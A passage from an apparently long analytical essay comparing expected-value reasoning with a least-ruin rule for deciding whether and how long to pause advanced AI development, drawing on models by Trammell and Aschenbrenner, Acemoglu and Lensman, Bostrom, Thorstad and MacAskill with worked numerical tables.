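Whether waiting is safer also depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish *state risk*, which builds up for as long as the world stays at a dangerous level of technology, from *transition risk*, which comes from developing something new. Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, and a first experiment with an untested technology poses a transition risk.

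The December 2024 version of their paper begins with state risk alone, meaning that each level of technology carries a certain yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk is roughly each level's yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there, added up across levels. A dangerous stretch of progress that takes 20 years at 0.1% a year carries a total risk of about 2%, and getting through it in ten years cuts that to about 1%. Faster progress may lead to more dangerous technology sooner, but the world also spends less time with it.

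Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary speed-up makes no difference. A permanent speed-up can make survival possible, because the yearly risk may then fall quickly enough. Under permanent stagnation, the yearly risk never falls, so catastrophe is certain. However, a modest change in speed can have little effect. In their simulation, jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of long-term survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

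Transition risk, by contrast, comes from each risky step rather than from the passage of time. Ten experiments that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe have a combined risk of 9.6%, whether they take ten years or twenty. If rushing raises the risk of each to 1.5%, the combined risk is 14%. Cancelling the experiments avoids the risk altogether, so permanent stagnation is the safest course when all risk is transition risk.

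Most real technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. Suppose that a certain amount of progress leads to lasting safety, that the world faces a 0.2% risk every year until then, and that rushing makes the work itself more dangerous.

| Time taken | Risk from time | Risk from progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| 5 years | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 10 years | 2% | 2% | 4% |
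| 20 years | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| 40 years | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |

In this made-up example, taking ten years is safest. If the pace is slower than that, speeding up toward it reduces the risk of ruin and brings the benefits sooner, so the least-ruin rule and expected value agree. They may conflict at faster paces. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

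2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, goes further, concluding from the paper that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The paper's result also concerns speeding up technology as a whole, such as vaccines and pathogen engineering together, rather than only one of them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

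They also give an example in which acceleration is fatal. Safety methods improve over time at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast the dangerous technology advances. If the technology advances slowly enough, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it advances too fast, safety never catches up and catastrophe becomes certain. Many people who want to slow AI down believe the world is in a situation like this. Pausing work on more capable systems while safety research continues is also very different from the general stagnation the paper warns about.

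### Why the risk might rise and then fall

So far, the yearly risk has depended only on technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning dangerous production methods or paying for pandemic detection. New technology always makes the world more dangerous unless the planner responds. The planner maximises expected utility, discounts the future at 2% a year and gives survival no special priority.

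While people are relatively poor, extra consumption is worth more to the planner than extra safety, so the yearly risk rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less, while the future that a catastrophe would destroy becomes more valuable. Eventually, the planner spends a growing share of income on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some have proposed for pollution. In the simulation, the yearly risk peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now.

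The yearly risk falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if γ is above 1, which is also the condition for bounded utility. With log utility, the risk eventually shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the time elapsed. Risks that shrink this slowly add up without limit, so catastrophe is certain under a policy that maximises expected utility. Permanent survival also requires that spending the proceeds of new technology on safety can reduce the risk without making people poorer.

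Growth then has a second benefit, because it makes people willing to pay for safety sooner. It can even reduce transition risk. If γ is 2 or less and society is already paying for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk under fairly weak conditions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this part of the model favours acceleration, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases might do this, but safety equipment has to be bought for every laboratory.

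The main weakness is the assumption of a planner. In a discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. According to the *Summary*, Thorstad objected that a 2020 version linked risk to consumption, although the most worrying risks come from technology. The later model links risk to technology, which largely answers Thorstad's objection, but it does not answer Shulman's. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion could be reversed if policy failed severely enough and for long enough, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal.

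### Waiting for information

Expected value can also favour delay without any special aversion to ruin. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Launching it leads to a future worth 1.5 if it is safe, and to ruin, worth 0, if it is dangerous. Never launching it leads to a future worth 1. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, which is better than never launching. But if waiting a few years would reveal whether the system is dangerous, people could launch it only if it is safe. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 1.4, before subtracting any losses from the delay.

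This advantage exists only because the mistake is irreversible. If people could undo a bad launch without losing anything, launching now would also be worth 1.4. The advantage disappears if people learn nothing by waiting, if waiting carries more than a 14% risk of ruin from other causes, or if the delay is more likely than not to become permanent.

Acemoglu and Lensman develop this reasoning for a technology that many industries could adopt. The new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, each industry using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some industries cannot switch back. Each year without bad news lowers the chance that the technology is harmful. If that chance starts at 20%, and the harm from a harmful technology comes to light at a rate of 10% a year, it falls to about 8% after ten years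 without bad news and 3% after twenty.

An industry should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from not being able to switch back. Suppose the new technology starts out 10% more productive than the old one, the old one grows at 2% a year and the new one at 3%, and half of the industries using the new one could not switch back. If the damage would equal the new technology's entire output, the paper's formula gives a wait of about ten years at a discount rate of 4%. If the damage would be twice as large, the wait is about 19 years. If every industry could switch back, there would be no reason to wait.

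Faster growth can lengthen the optimal wait. In the example with the larger damage, raising the new technology's growth rate from 3% to 3.5% increases the wait from 19 years to 21. A more powerful technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay gives up only a small share of them. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk-neutral, so this caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning.

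The result depends on the damage being at least as large as the benefits, and on the old technology being safe, since the model includes no background risk that AI could reduce. Most importantly, it depends on people learning at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this mainly for simplicity. The assumption is reasonable for disinformation, which researchers can study while few people use the tools, but less so for loss of control to a kind of system that nobody has built yet. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once the full system exists and researchers can test it. If he is right, people would learn less by waiting before that point than by waiting after it.

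The length of the delay need not be fixed in advance. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests starting with a one-month pause and extending it if that still looks worthwhile, so that each decision uses the latest information. A pause that ends unless someone renews it is also less likely to become permanent by neglect. Companies left to themselves would probably not wait long enough because, as Acemoglu and Lensman point out, they bear only part of the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful.

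## How large must the future be for the two to agree?

If humanity would last only a century after building advanced AI, a ten-year pause would give up a tenth of everything the technology could bring. If humanity would last a billion years, the pause would give up a negligible fraction, while extinction would still destroy the whole. A longer future therefore brings the advice from maximising expected value closer to that of the least-ruin rule, as long as delay is the pause's only drawback.

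### From speed to safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an apparent case for haste. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that each could support 10 billion people. Each second of delay in settling them would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if computers could run human minds. A utilitarian who values every possible life equally might conclude that nothing matters as much as faster technology.

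Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because extinction would prevent all of those lives, while delay would prevent only a few years' worth. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth "a delay of over 10 million years", which is 1% of a billion years. For a utilitarian, he writes, maximising expected utility simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" Maximising expected value therefore gives nearly the same advice as the least-ruin rule. He makes an exception for people with a person-affecting view, who have to trade safety against speed.

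He later proposed *maxipok*, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a totalitarian regime that never ends. The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

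### The share lost by waiting

Suppose that launching an AI system now would lead, if it went well, to *T* equally good years, ending on a fixed date when the stars burn out. Waiting *D* years would make the launch safe but lose *D* of the good years. Launching now at a risk *x* is worth (1 − *x*) × *T*, and waiting is worth *T* − *D*. The two are equal when

*x* = *D*/*T*.

| Length of the future | Risk worth taking to avoid a 1-year delay | To avoid a 10-year delay | To avoid a 50-year delay |
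|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 million |

The number of people alive in each year does not appear in the formula. If every future year contained a trillion times as many people, extinction and a year's delay would each lose a trillion times as much. So Bostrom's huge figures for lives lost per second make no difference to the choice between speed and safety. Someone who expects eight billion people to stay on Earth for a billion years should be just as unwilling to gamble as someone who expects humanity to fill the supercluster for just as long.

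The formula slightly overstates the loss from delay, because it gives the years of waiting no value. If a year of waiting is half as good as a year after the launch, the loss halves. Growth increases the loss. If settlers spread outwards at a steady speed and the value of each year rises with the cube of time, a delay loses about 4*D*/*T* of the future's value. For a ten-year delay in a billion-year future, that is still only 1 part in 25 million.

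Waiting has the higher expected value, as well as the lower risk of ruin, if the length of the future, *T*, is greater than the length of the delay, *D*, divided by the reduction in risk. A ten-year pause that lowers the total risk of ruin by one percentage point is worthwhile if the future is longer than 1,000 years. If the pause lowers the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the future has to be longer than 100,000 years.

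As the expected future gets longer, background risk soon matters far more than lost time. At the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, a ten-year wait carries about a 1% risk of extinction. In a billion-year future, that is an expected loss of about ten million years, a million times the ten years lost by waiting. People who expect such a future can ignore the benefits of arriving early and compare options only on safety, as they would under the least-ruin rule.

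Even a little pure time preference undoes this result. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future is worth about 100 years of undiscounted benefits, so one percentage point of risk is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. Bostrom's comparison depends on rejecting such discounting, as he notes utilitarians usually do.

### When holding back closes off the future

A permanent ban could forgo almost all of the future's value instead of a few years of it. Suppose that humanity would survive equally long with or without advanced AI, but could settle other stars only with its help, and that this would make the future 100,000 times as valuable. The gain ratio *R* is then 100,000, and the break-even risk is 99.999%. A least-ruin rule that counted only extinction would still choose the ban if the ban made extinction even slightly less likely. In this case, a larger future increases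 the disagreement between the two methods.

The two rules agree again if the ban itself counts as ruin. It would under Bostrom's definition, because it would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could achieve. Maxipok and expected value would then both recommend launching at any risk short of certain catastrophe, although almost everyone would refuse that gamble.

As with anti-ageing medicine, the break-even risk falls sharply if people might get the same benefit without AI. A 90% chance of reaching the large future another way would lower that risk to about 10%. A ban can also be temporary. The one Lord Hunt supports would end once developers met its conditions, so the expected loss depends mainly on the chance that it becomes permanent. If a ten-year pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent and closing off a billion-year future, avoiding the pause is worth about a 1% risk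 of extinction. That is a million times the risk worth taking to avoid only a ten-year delay.

### How long can humanity expect to last?

Bostrom's billion years is the lifespan of galaxies, but humanity may not last nearly that long. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction makes the expected future small, so the people most worried about extinction have less reason than they think to treat preventing it as overwhelmingly important.

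Thorstad starts with a simple model by Toby Ord, in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is nearly 1,000 if *r* is 0.1% but only four if *r* is 20%. Thorstad uses 20% to represent the views of pessimists. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

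If *T* is 400 years, Bostrom's one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of only four years. Avoiding a ten-year delay would justify accepting a risk of up to 2.5%, so maximising expected value can easily conflict with the least-ruin rule over a pause.

The model also limits what safety can achieve. Removing all of the coming century's risk, but none of the risk after it, is worth exactly one century, however large the century's risk is. Thorstad's result about halving a risk doesn't depend on the size of the risk either.

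Thorstad then assumes that later centuries are more valuable. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 present centuries when the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. In the simple model with a 20% risk, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth just over half a century.

### Will the danger pass?

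These results change if the risk is high now but will soon fall. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis, a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan thought that technological civilisations either learn to control their dangerous powers or destroy themselves soon after gaining them.

The table gives the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%. The risk otherwise stays at 20% a century during the dangerous period, then drops permanently to a lower level.

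| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for a two-century danger followed by a 0.1% risk, but his formula and table give 16.) The danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same daily chance for a year. The person facing the dangerous weekend has good reason to spend heavily on surviving until Monday, while the person facing the dangerous year will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

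Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Pessimists think it is high because people have invented powerful technologies, and future technologies will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. Greater international unity, for example, would give governments more reason to prevent extinction because they would be protecting everyone. But for a country with 5% of the world's people, this would raise the stakes at most twentyfold, and the later risk has to fall much further than that. Safety technology can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to aim them at it.

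He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the danger by managing other risks, although that possibility greatly affects when to launch it. If AI would end a risk of 20% a century, each decade of waiting carries about a 2.2% chance of extinction, so launching now is better if the launch carries a lower risk than that. But if AI would leave the other risks unchanged, and after two centuries they would fall to 0.1% a century anyway, the expected future is about 64,000 years. Avoiding a ten-year delay then justifies a risk of only about 0.02%.

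*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall almost to zero. It makes this point about long-term priorities in general, but the point also applies here. Suppose someone is 99% sure that humanity can expect only 400 more years and gives a 1% chance to a billion. The average is about 10 million years, so avoiding a ten-year delay justifies a risk of at most about one in a million. The average would fall to 1,400 years only if they gave the billion-year future a one-in-a-million chance. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that such confidence, in either direction, would be unjustified.

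This is a good reply to anyone who maximises expected value. It also means a possibility they consider 99% likely to be false settles the decision. Some people will think this counts against expected value reasoning, but it does not make the estimate of *T* wrong.

The same averaging matters for smaller disagreements. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that the Stern Review's risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should expect a future of 5,500 years, the average of the 1,000 and 10,000 years that the two risks imply. Averaging the risks first would give only about 1,800 years.

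### What the growth of value adds

Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the work of Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski on these models. It measures time in years instead of centuries and varies how long a safety measure lasts. In one example, extinction risk is 20% over the next century and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth about 29 years of the world as it is now.

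The next table shows the value of a much smaller improvement, which cuts the existing risk by one ten-thousandth and also lasts five years. The unit is again a year of the present world.

| How the value of a year changes | If the risk never falls | If it falls after a time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.0005 years (about 4 hours) | 0.009 years (about 3 days) |
| Grows with the square of time | 0.025 years (about 9 days) | 182 years |
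| Grows with the cube of time | 0.34 years (about 4 months) | 54,600 years |

A fall in risk makes the measure 18 times as valuable if the value of a year stays constant, and about 160,000 times as valuable if that value grows with the cube of time. Adding a second dangerous period several centuries later reduces the figures in the last column by only about a fifth. People who agree about today's risk could therefore disagree enormously about the value of reducing it if they have different beliefs about space settlement and the safety of later centuries.

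Even in the optimistic column, the assumed future is much shorter than Bostrom's, because a lasting risk of 0.01% a year gives humanity less than a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of surviving for a million years. If the value of a year stays constant, the expected future is about 8,000 years, and avoiding a ten-year delay is worth a risk of about 0.1%. The largest figures in the table come from growth in value rather than a long future.

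### Good futures of very different value

So far, we have assumed that every future in which humanity survives and reaches the stars is equally good. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by MacAskill and co-authors for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such futures could differ greatly in value. A civilisation might survive for a billion years but treat conscious digital beings as property, or devote most of its resources to the ambitions of a few rulers.

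MacAskill's opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. He says these figures are close to his own views. Removing all the risk would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising the future's quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

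A lasting difference in quality can make expected value and least ruin disagree again, however long the future is. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments can eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian control would make every later year 5% worse. Under maxipok, they should form it. But if the better future is worth 1, forming the world government has an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for accepting the risk. The comparison is the same whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion.

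A pause in AI development could also change how good the future is afterwards. It might give people time to agree on how to treat digital beings, or it might lead to a powerful and oppressive system of enforcement. The table shows how much launch risk is worth taking to avoid a ten-year pause that would make the launch safe.

| Effect of the pause on every later year | Future of 100 years | Future of 10,000 years | Future of 1 billion years |
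|---|---|---|---|
| 5% worse | 14.5% | 5.1% | 5% |
| No change | 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 5% better | 5.5% | None | None |

In the bottom row, the pause would have the higher expected value in a very long future even if it raised the total risk of extinction by nearly five percentage points. Under the least-ruin rule, any increase in that risk would be enough to favour launching instead.

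Maxipok would still work if nearly every possible future had either almost no value or about the same high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *dichotomy*, and consider several ways to defend it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually discover what is best and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

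Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and that most decent futures would come close to it. This has some appeal. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people already sounds nearly as good as a world could be, and few people would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. But a limit on how bad things can get is much harder to believe in, since ten times as much torture seems about ten times as bad. If only goodness has a limit, even a tiny chance of a vast, terrible future could make survival bad in expectation, and preventing extinction would then be the wrong goal.

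A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any other likely use, so all but the best futures are nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this. They point out that even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space, and the value of the future would then depend on how much of space was put to the best use, which could be anything from none to all.

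Their argument also requires that differences made now will last. Empires and moral codes have usually faded, which suggests only extinction has permanent effects. MacAskill and Assadi think AI could change this, because a system enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly and keep the same rules in place indefinitely. They also suggest that distant star systems might be easy to defend, so the first division of space could be permanent. Both mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has tested either over even a century.

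MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that it is hard to know what would improve the long-term future, so he claims only that work to improve it is about as important as preventing extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls his central argument "surprisingly robust" but criticises the series for speculating too much about how the future will go. Other critics say that people can secure survival first and improve the future later. A reply in Forethought's newsletter calls this argument overstated, and the argument would clearly fail if the launch of advanced AI permanently fixed the rules.

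AI also makes it harder to separate surviving from doing well. A participant in the online debate *Discussion Thread* argues that AI risk is almost entirely about the value of futures in which "we" survive, because AI systems could carry on a civilisation of their own even if every human died. Someone who accepts this has to judge how good that civilisation would be. A rule that only minimises the chance of extinction leaves out that judgement, and maxipok reduces it to a yes or no.

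## Does the choice to pause turn on the disagreement?

People who call for a pause in AI development may want a few months of extra testing, a delay of several decades or a permanent ban. Waiting gives researchers time to make a launch safer, but it prolongs the dangers that a successful launch would end. The best length of pause depends on how fast researchers can make the launch safer and on whose losses during the wait count.

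### When the least-ruin rule stops waiting

Let *p* be the risk that launching an AI system today would cause human extinction, and *s* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Let *b* be the hazard of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would end. Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about *s* × *p*. It also adds a background risk of *b*, but this makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *b* × (1 − *p*). Someone following the least-ruin rule therefore waits as long as

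*s* × *p* > *b* × (1 − *p*)

and launches once *p* has fallen to *b*/(*s* + *b*). Bostrom describes an earlier model by Binder (2021) with the same stopping point, where the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportion, only as fast as the background hazard.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. Under the least-ruin rule, we would wait about 30 years, until the launch risk is down to 1%. The background risk over those years adds another 3%, so the total is just under 4%. Waiting a century would be worse than waiting ten years, because the background risk keeps adding up after the launch has become almost safe.

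The length of the wait is sensitive to the background risk, *b*. It is 53 years at 0.01% a year and eight years at 1%. This risk should include only the dangers that AI would remove. If a successful launch left nuclear war and pandemics as likely as before, waiting would add no risk, and the least-ruin rule would never give a reason to stop waiting.

A permanent ban is the least-ruin choice only if the total future background risk is less than the lowest launch risk that research could ever reach. Suppose research could never get the launch risk below 5%, and background risk would fade so quickly that it totalled 2% over the whole future. The least-ruin rule would then favour the ban, but expected value would favour an eventual launch if the future with AI were more than about 3% better than the future without it. So the two methods can conflict over a permanent ban even when both count the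 same people.

### Whose lives decide the length of the wait

For a delay of decades, the method matters much less. On an impersonal view with a vast future, the years lost to waiting are negligible, so the wait with the highest expected value is again about 30 years. Assuming that the years of waiting have no value, it falls to 23 years if humanity would last 1,000 years and to six and a half if it would last only 100.

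Now count only the life-years of people alive today, using Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 a year before a launch and 1/1,400 after a successful one. Waiting then costs far more, because 2.5% of these people die each year instead of a 0.1% chance that everyone does. Expected life-years are highest when the launch risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the two death rates. In the example this is 19.4%, which takes about three and a half months to reach.

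The least-ruin rule gives almost the same answer if the aim is to minimise each living person's chance of dying over the next century.

| Method | Humanity's survival | People alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Least ruin | 30 years | 2.8 months |
| Expected value | 30 years, if the future is vast | 3.5 months |

Changing who counts moves the launch date by three decades, compared with less than a month for switching between maximising expected value and following the least-ruin rule. Two people who both maximise expected value can therefore disagree far more about a pause than either does with someone who counts the same people but follows the least-ruin rule.

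They have much less to argue about if the pause is short.

| Launch date | Total risk of extinction | Expected years left for people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1,120 |
| After 6 months | 19.1% | 1,120 |
| After 1 year | 18.2% | 1,119 |
| After 5 years | 12.6% | 1,090 |
| After 10 years | 8.3% | 1,019 |
| After 30 years | 3.9% | 676 |
| After 100 years | 9.5% | 152 |
| Never | Certain eventually | 40 |

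A one-year pause reduces existing people's expected life by less than a year out of 1,120, and the risk of extinction by nearly two percentage points. Even a five-year pause reduces their expected life-years by under 3%. Someone unsure how much weight future people deserve could accept a five-year pause without giving up much on either view. The same isn't true of a thirty-year pause, because more than half of the people alive today would die before the launch.

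### How fast safety research has to be

Bostrom calculates the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. The table shows some of his results for existing people, without discounting.

| Fall in launch risk each year | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
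| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

He calculates a wait of eight months for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, compounding the fall annually. At a continuous rate of 10%, the risk falls by only 9.5% over a year, and the wait is three and a half months. This small difference in the fall more than doubles the wait because a 20% risk is already close to the level at which existing people gain nothing by waiting. Neither figure is a very reliable recommendation, because any launch date in the first seven months gives existing people almost the same life expectancy.

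The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and progress in reducing it is moderate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless for existing people and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary.

Slow progress, by contrast, lengthens the wait under the least-ruin rule. If a 20% launch risk fell at a continuous rate of 1% a year, the rule would call for waiting 79 years to reduce the total risk from 20% to 16%. At 50% a year, it would call for waiting nine years, while maximising expected value for existing people would call for about three. Faster safety research therefore makes the launch safer and brings the waits under the two sets of values closer together.

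### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom also considers a pause that starts once a superintelligent system exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety research to progress fastest then, partly because the system could help. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that.

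The best pause for existing people is 3.6 months if the risk is 5% when the system arrives, 1.3 years if it is 20%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends. The finding that pauses should be short therefore depends heavily on the assumption that fast progress soon ends, and nobody knows how long fast progress would last.

On the same schedule, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the least-ruin rule would wait about 33 years. But most of the reduction in risk comes in the first 16 months, which lower the total from 20% to 10.6%. The next three decades only lower it to 7.8%. Both sets of values support the first part of the pause.

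The advice from the two aims differs more on what should happen before the pause. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, while research reduced the risk by 5% a year. Bostrom finds that, with a 20% starting risk, existing people would do best if developers could skip those ten years, pause for 1.3 years and launch. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But skipping the ten years would be worse for humanity's survival. It would raise the lowest achievable risk from 6.4% to 7.8%, because safety improves faster during those years than in the slow period at the end.

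The advice also assumes that developers would stop once they had the system, when releasing it would be most valuable. In Gan's model, too, a later pause can be better because stronger models make safety research more productive, although it gives no protection against earlier hazards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous system. Developers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so they might pass the intended stopping point without noticing. Governments would then have to control the use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones. This is a strong objection to relying on a late pause alone, but it does not show that an early pause would achieve as much per month as a late one.

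### Let tests set the date

A fixed launch date makes little sense if people can learn how dangerous a system is. In another of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker initially considers seven starting levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by a further 20%. A pass makes the lower starting risks more likely, and a fail does the opposite. The decision-maker launches once the evidence is good enough.

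If the system is five years away and research cuts the risk by 10% a year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and reduce the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. That would be an improvement under both methods. But in a scenario where the system already exists, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom still counts this as an improvement, because existing people reach the benefits sooner. Someone minimising humanity's risk of ruin would instead use the tests to launch only when further waiting no longer made survival more likely.

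Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to postpone a launch when a system fails one. Bostrom makes this point, but his model assumes they are willing.

### How a pause can backfire

All these calculations assume that a pause works as intended. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it might not, some of which would increase the launch risk. Developers might move to less cautious countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended, before people had any practice with intermediate systems.

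Other failures would slow safety research. Companies could spend effort on paperwork that does nothing to reduce the dangers, or respond to the campaign by sidelining their own safety researchers. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could also make people less willing to accept one later. The background risk might also rise if a recession made countries more hostile or existing AI systems spread dangerous abilities. In the scenario where the best pause is 1.3 years, doubling the ordinary death rate shortens it to under seven months.

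These are all plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them. In the worked example, a one-year pause lowers the total risk of extinction by 1.8 percentage points. If a backfire would add ten points to the launch risk, the pause would make humanity less safe once the chance of a backfire exceeded about 18%. This dispute is about how governments and companies would behave, and it matters just as much to someone trying to avoid ruin as to someone maximising expected value. Failed campaigns can also do some good, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

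### What the current proposals disagree about

The next table keeps the assumptions of the worked example but varies the launch risk today.

| Launch risk today | Wait for humanity's survival | Wait for existing people's life-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 years | None |
| 10% | 23 years | None |
| 20% | 30 years | 3.5 months |
| 50% | 39 years | 9.5 years |
| 99% | 46 years | 16 years |

If the risk is between about 1% and 19%, waiting is the best choice under only one of the two sets of values. Above 19%, it is best under both, but the best length of wait differs.

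Public arguments about AI seem to be mostly about facts of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, forecasts and beliefs about causes accounted for about two-thirds of the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, and values for 11%. However, speakers often left their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. Another limitation is that the guests were arguing about how dangerous AI is, and people who agree on that can still want pauses of very different lengths.

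In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, and they call for a global ban. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about the probability of catastrophe and the rate of safety progress. If the launch risk is 99% and research isn't reducing it, the best choice under Bostrom's model is never to launch, because existing people break even at a risk of 97%. If research were cutting the risk by 10% a year, the best choice would still be to wait 16 years. Bostrom also notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date but seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so their position is closer to a delay of decades than to a permanent ban.

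Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty for a halt lasting "potentially decades", led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring above 10²². Governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed on methods for making superintelligence safe.

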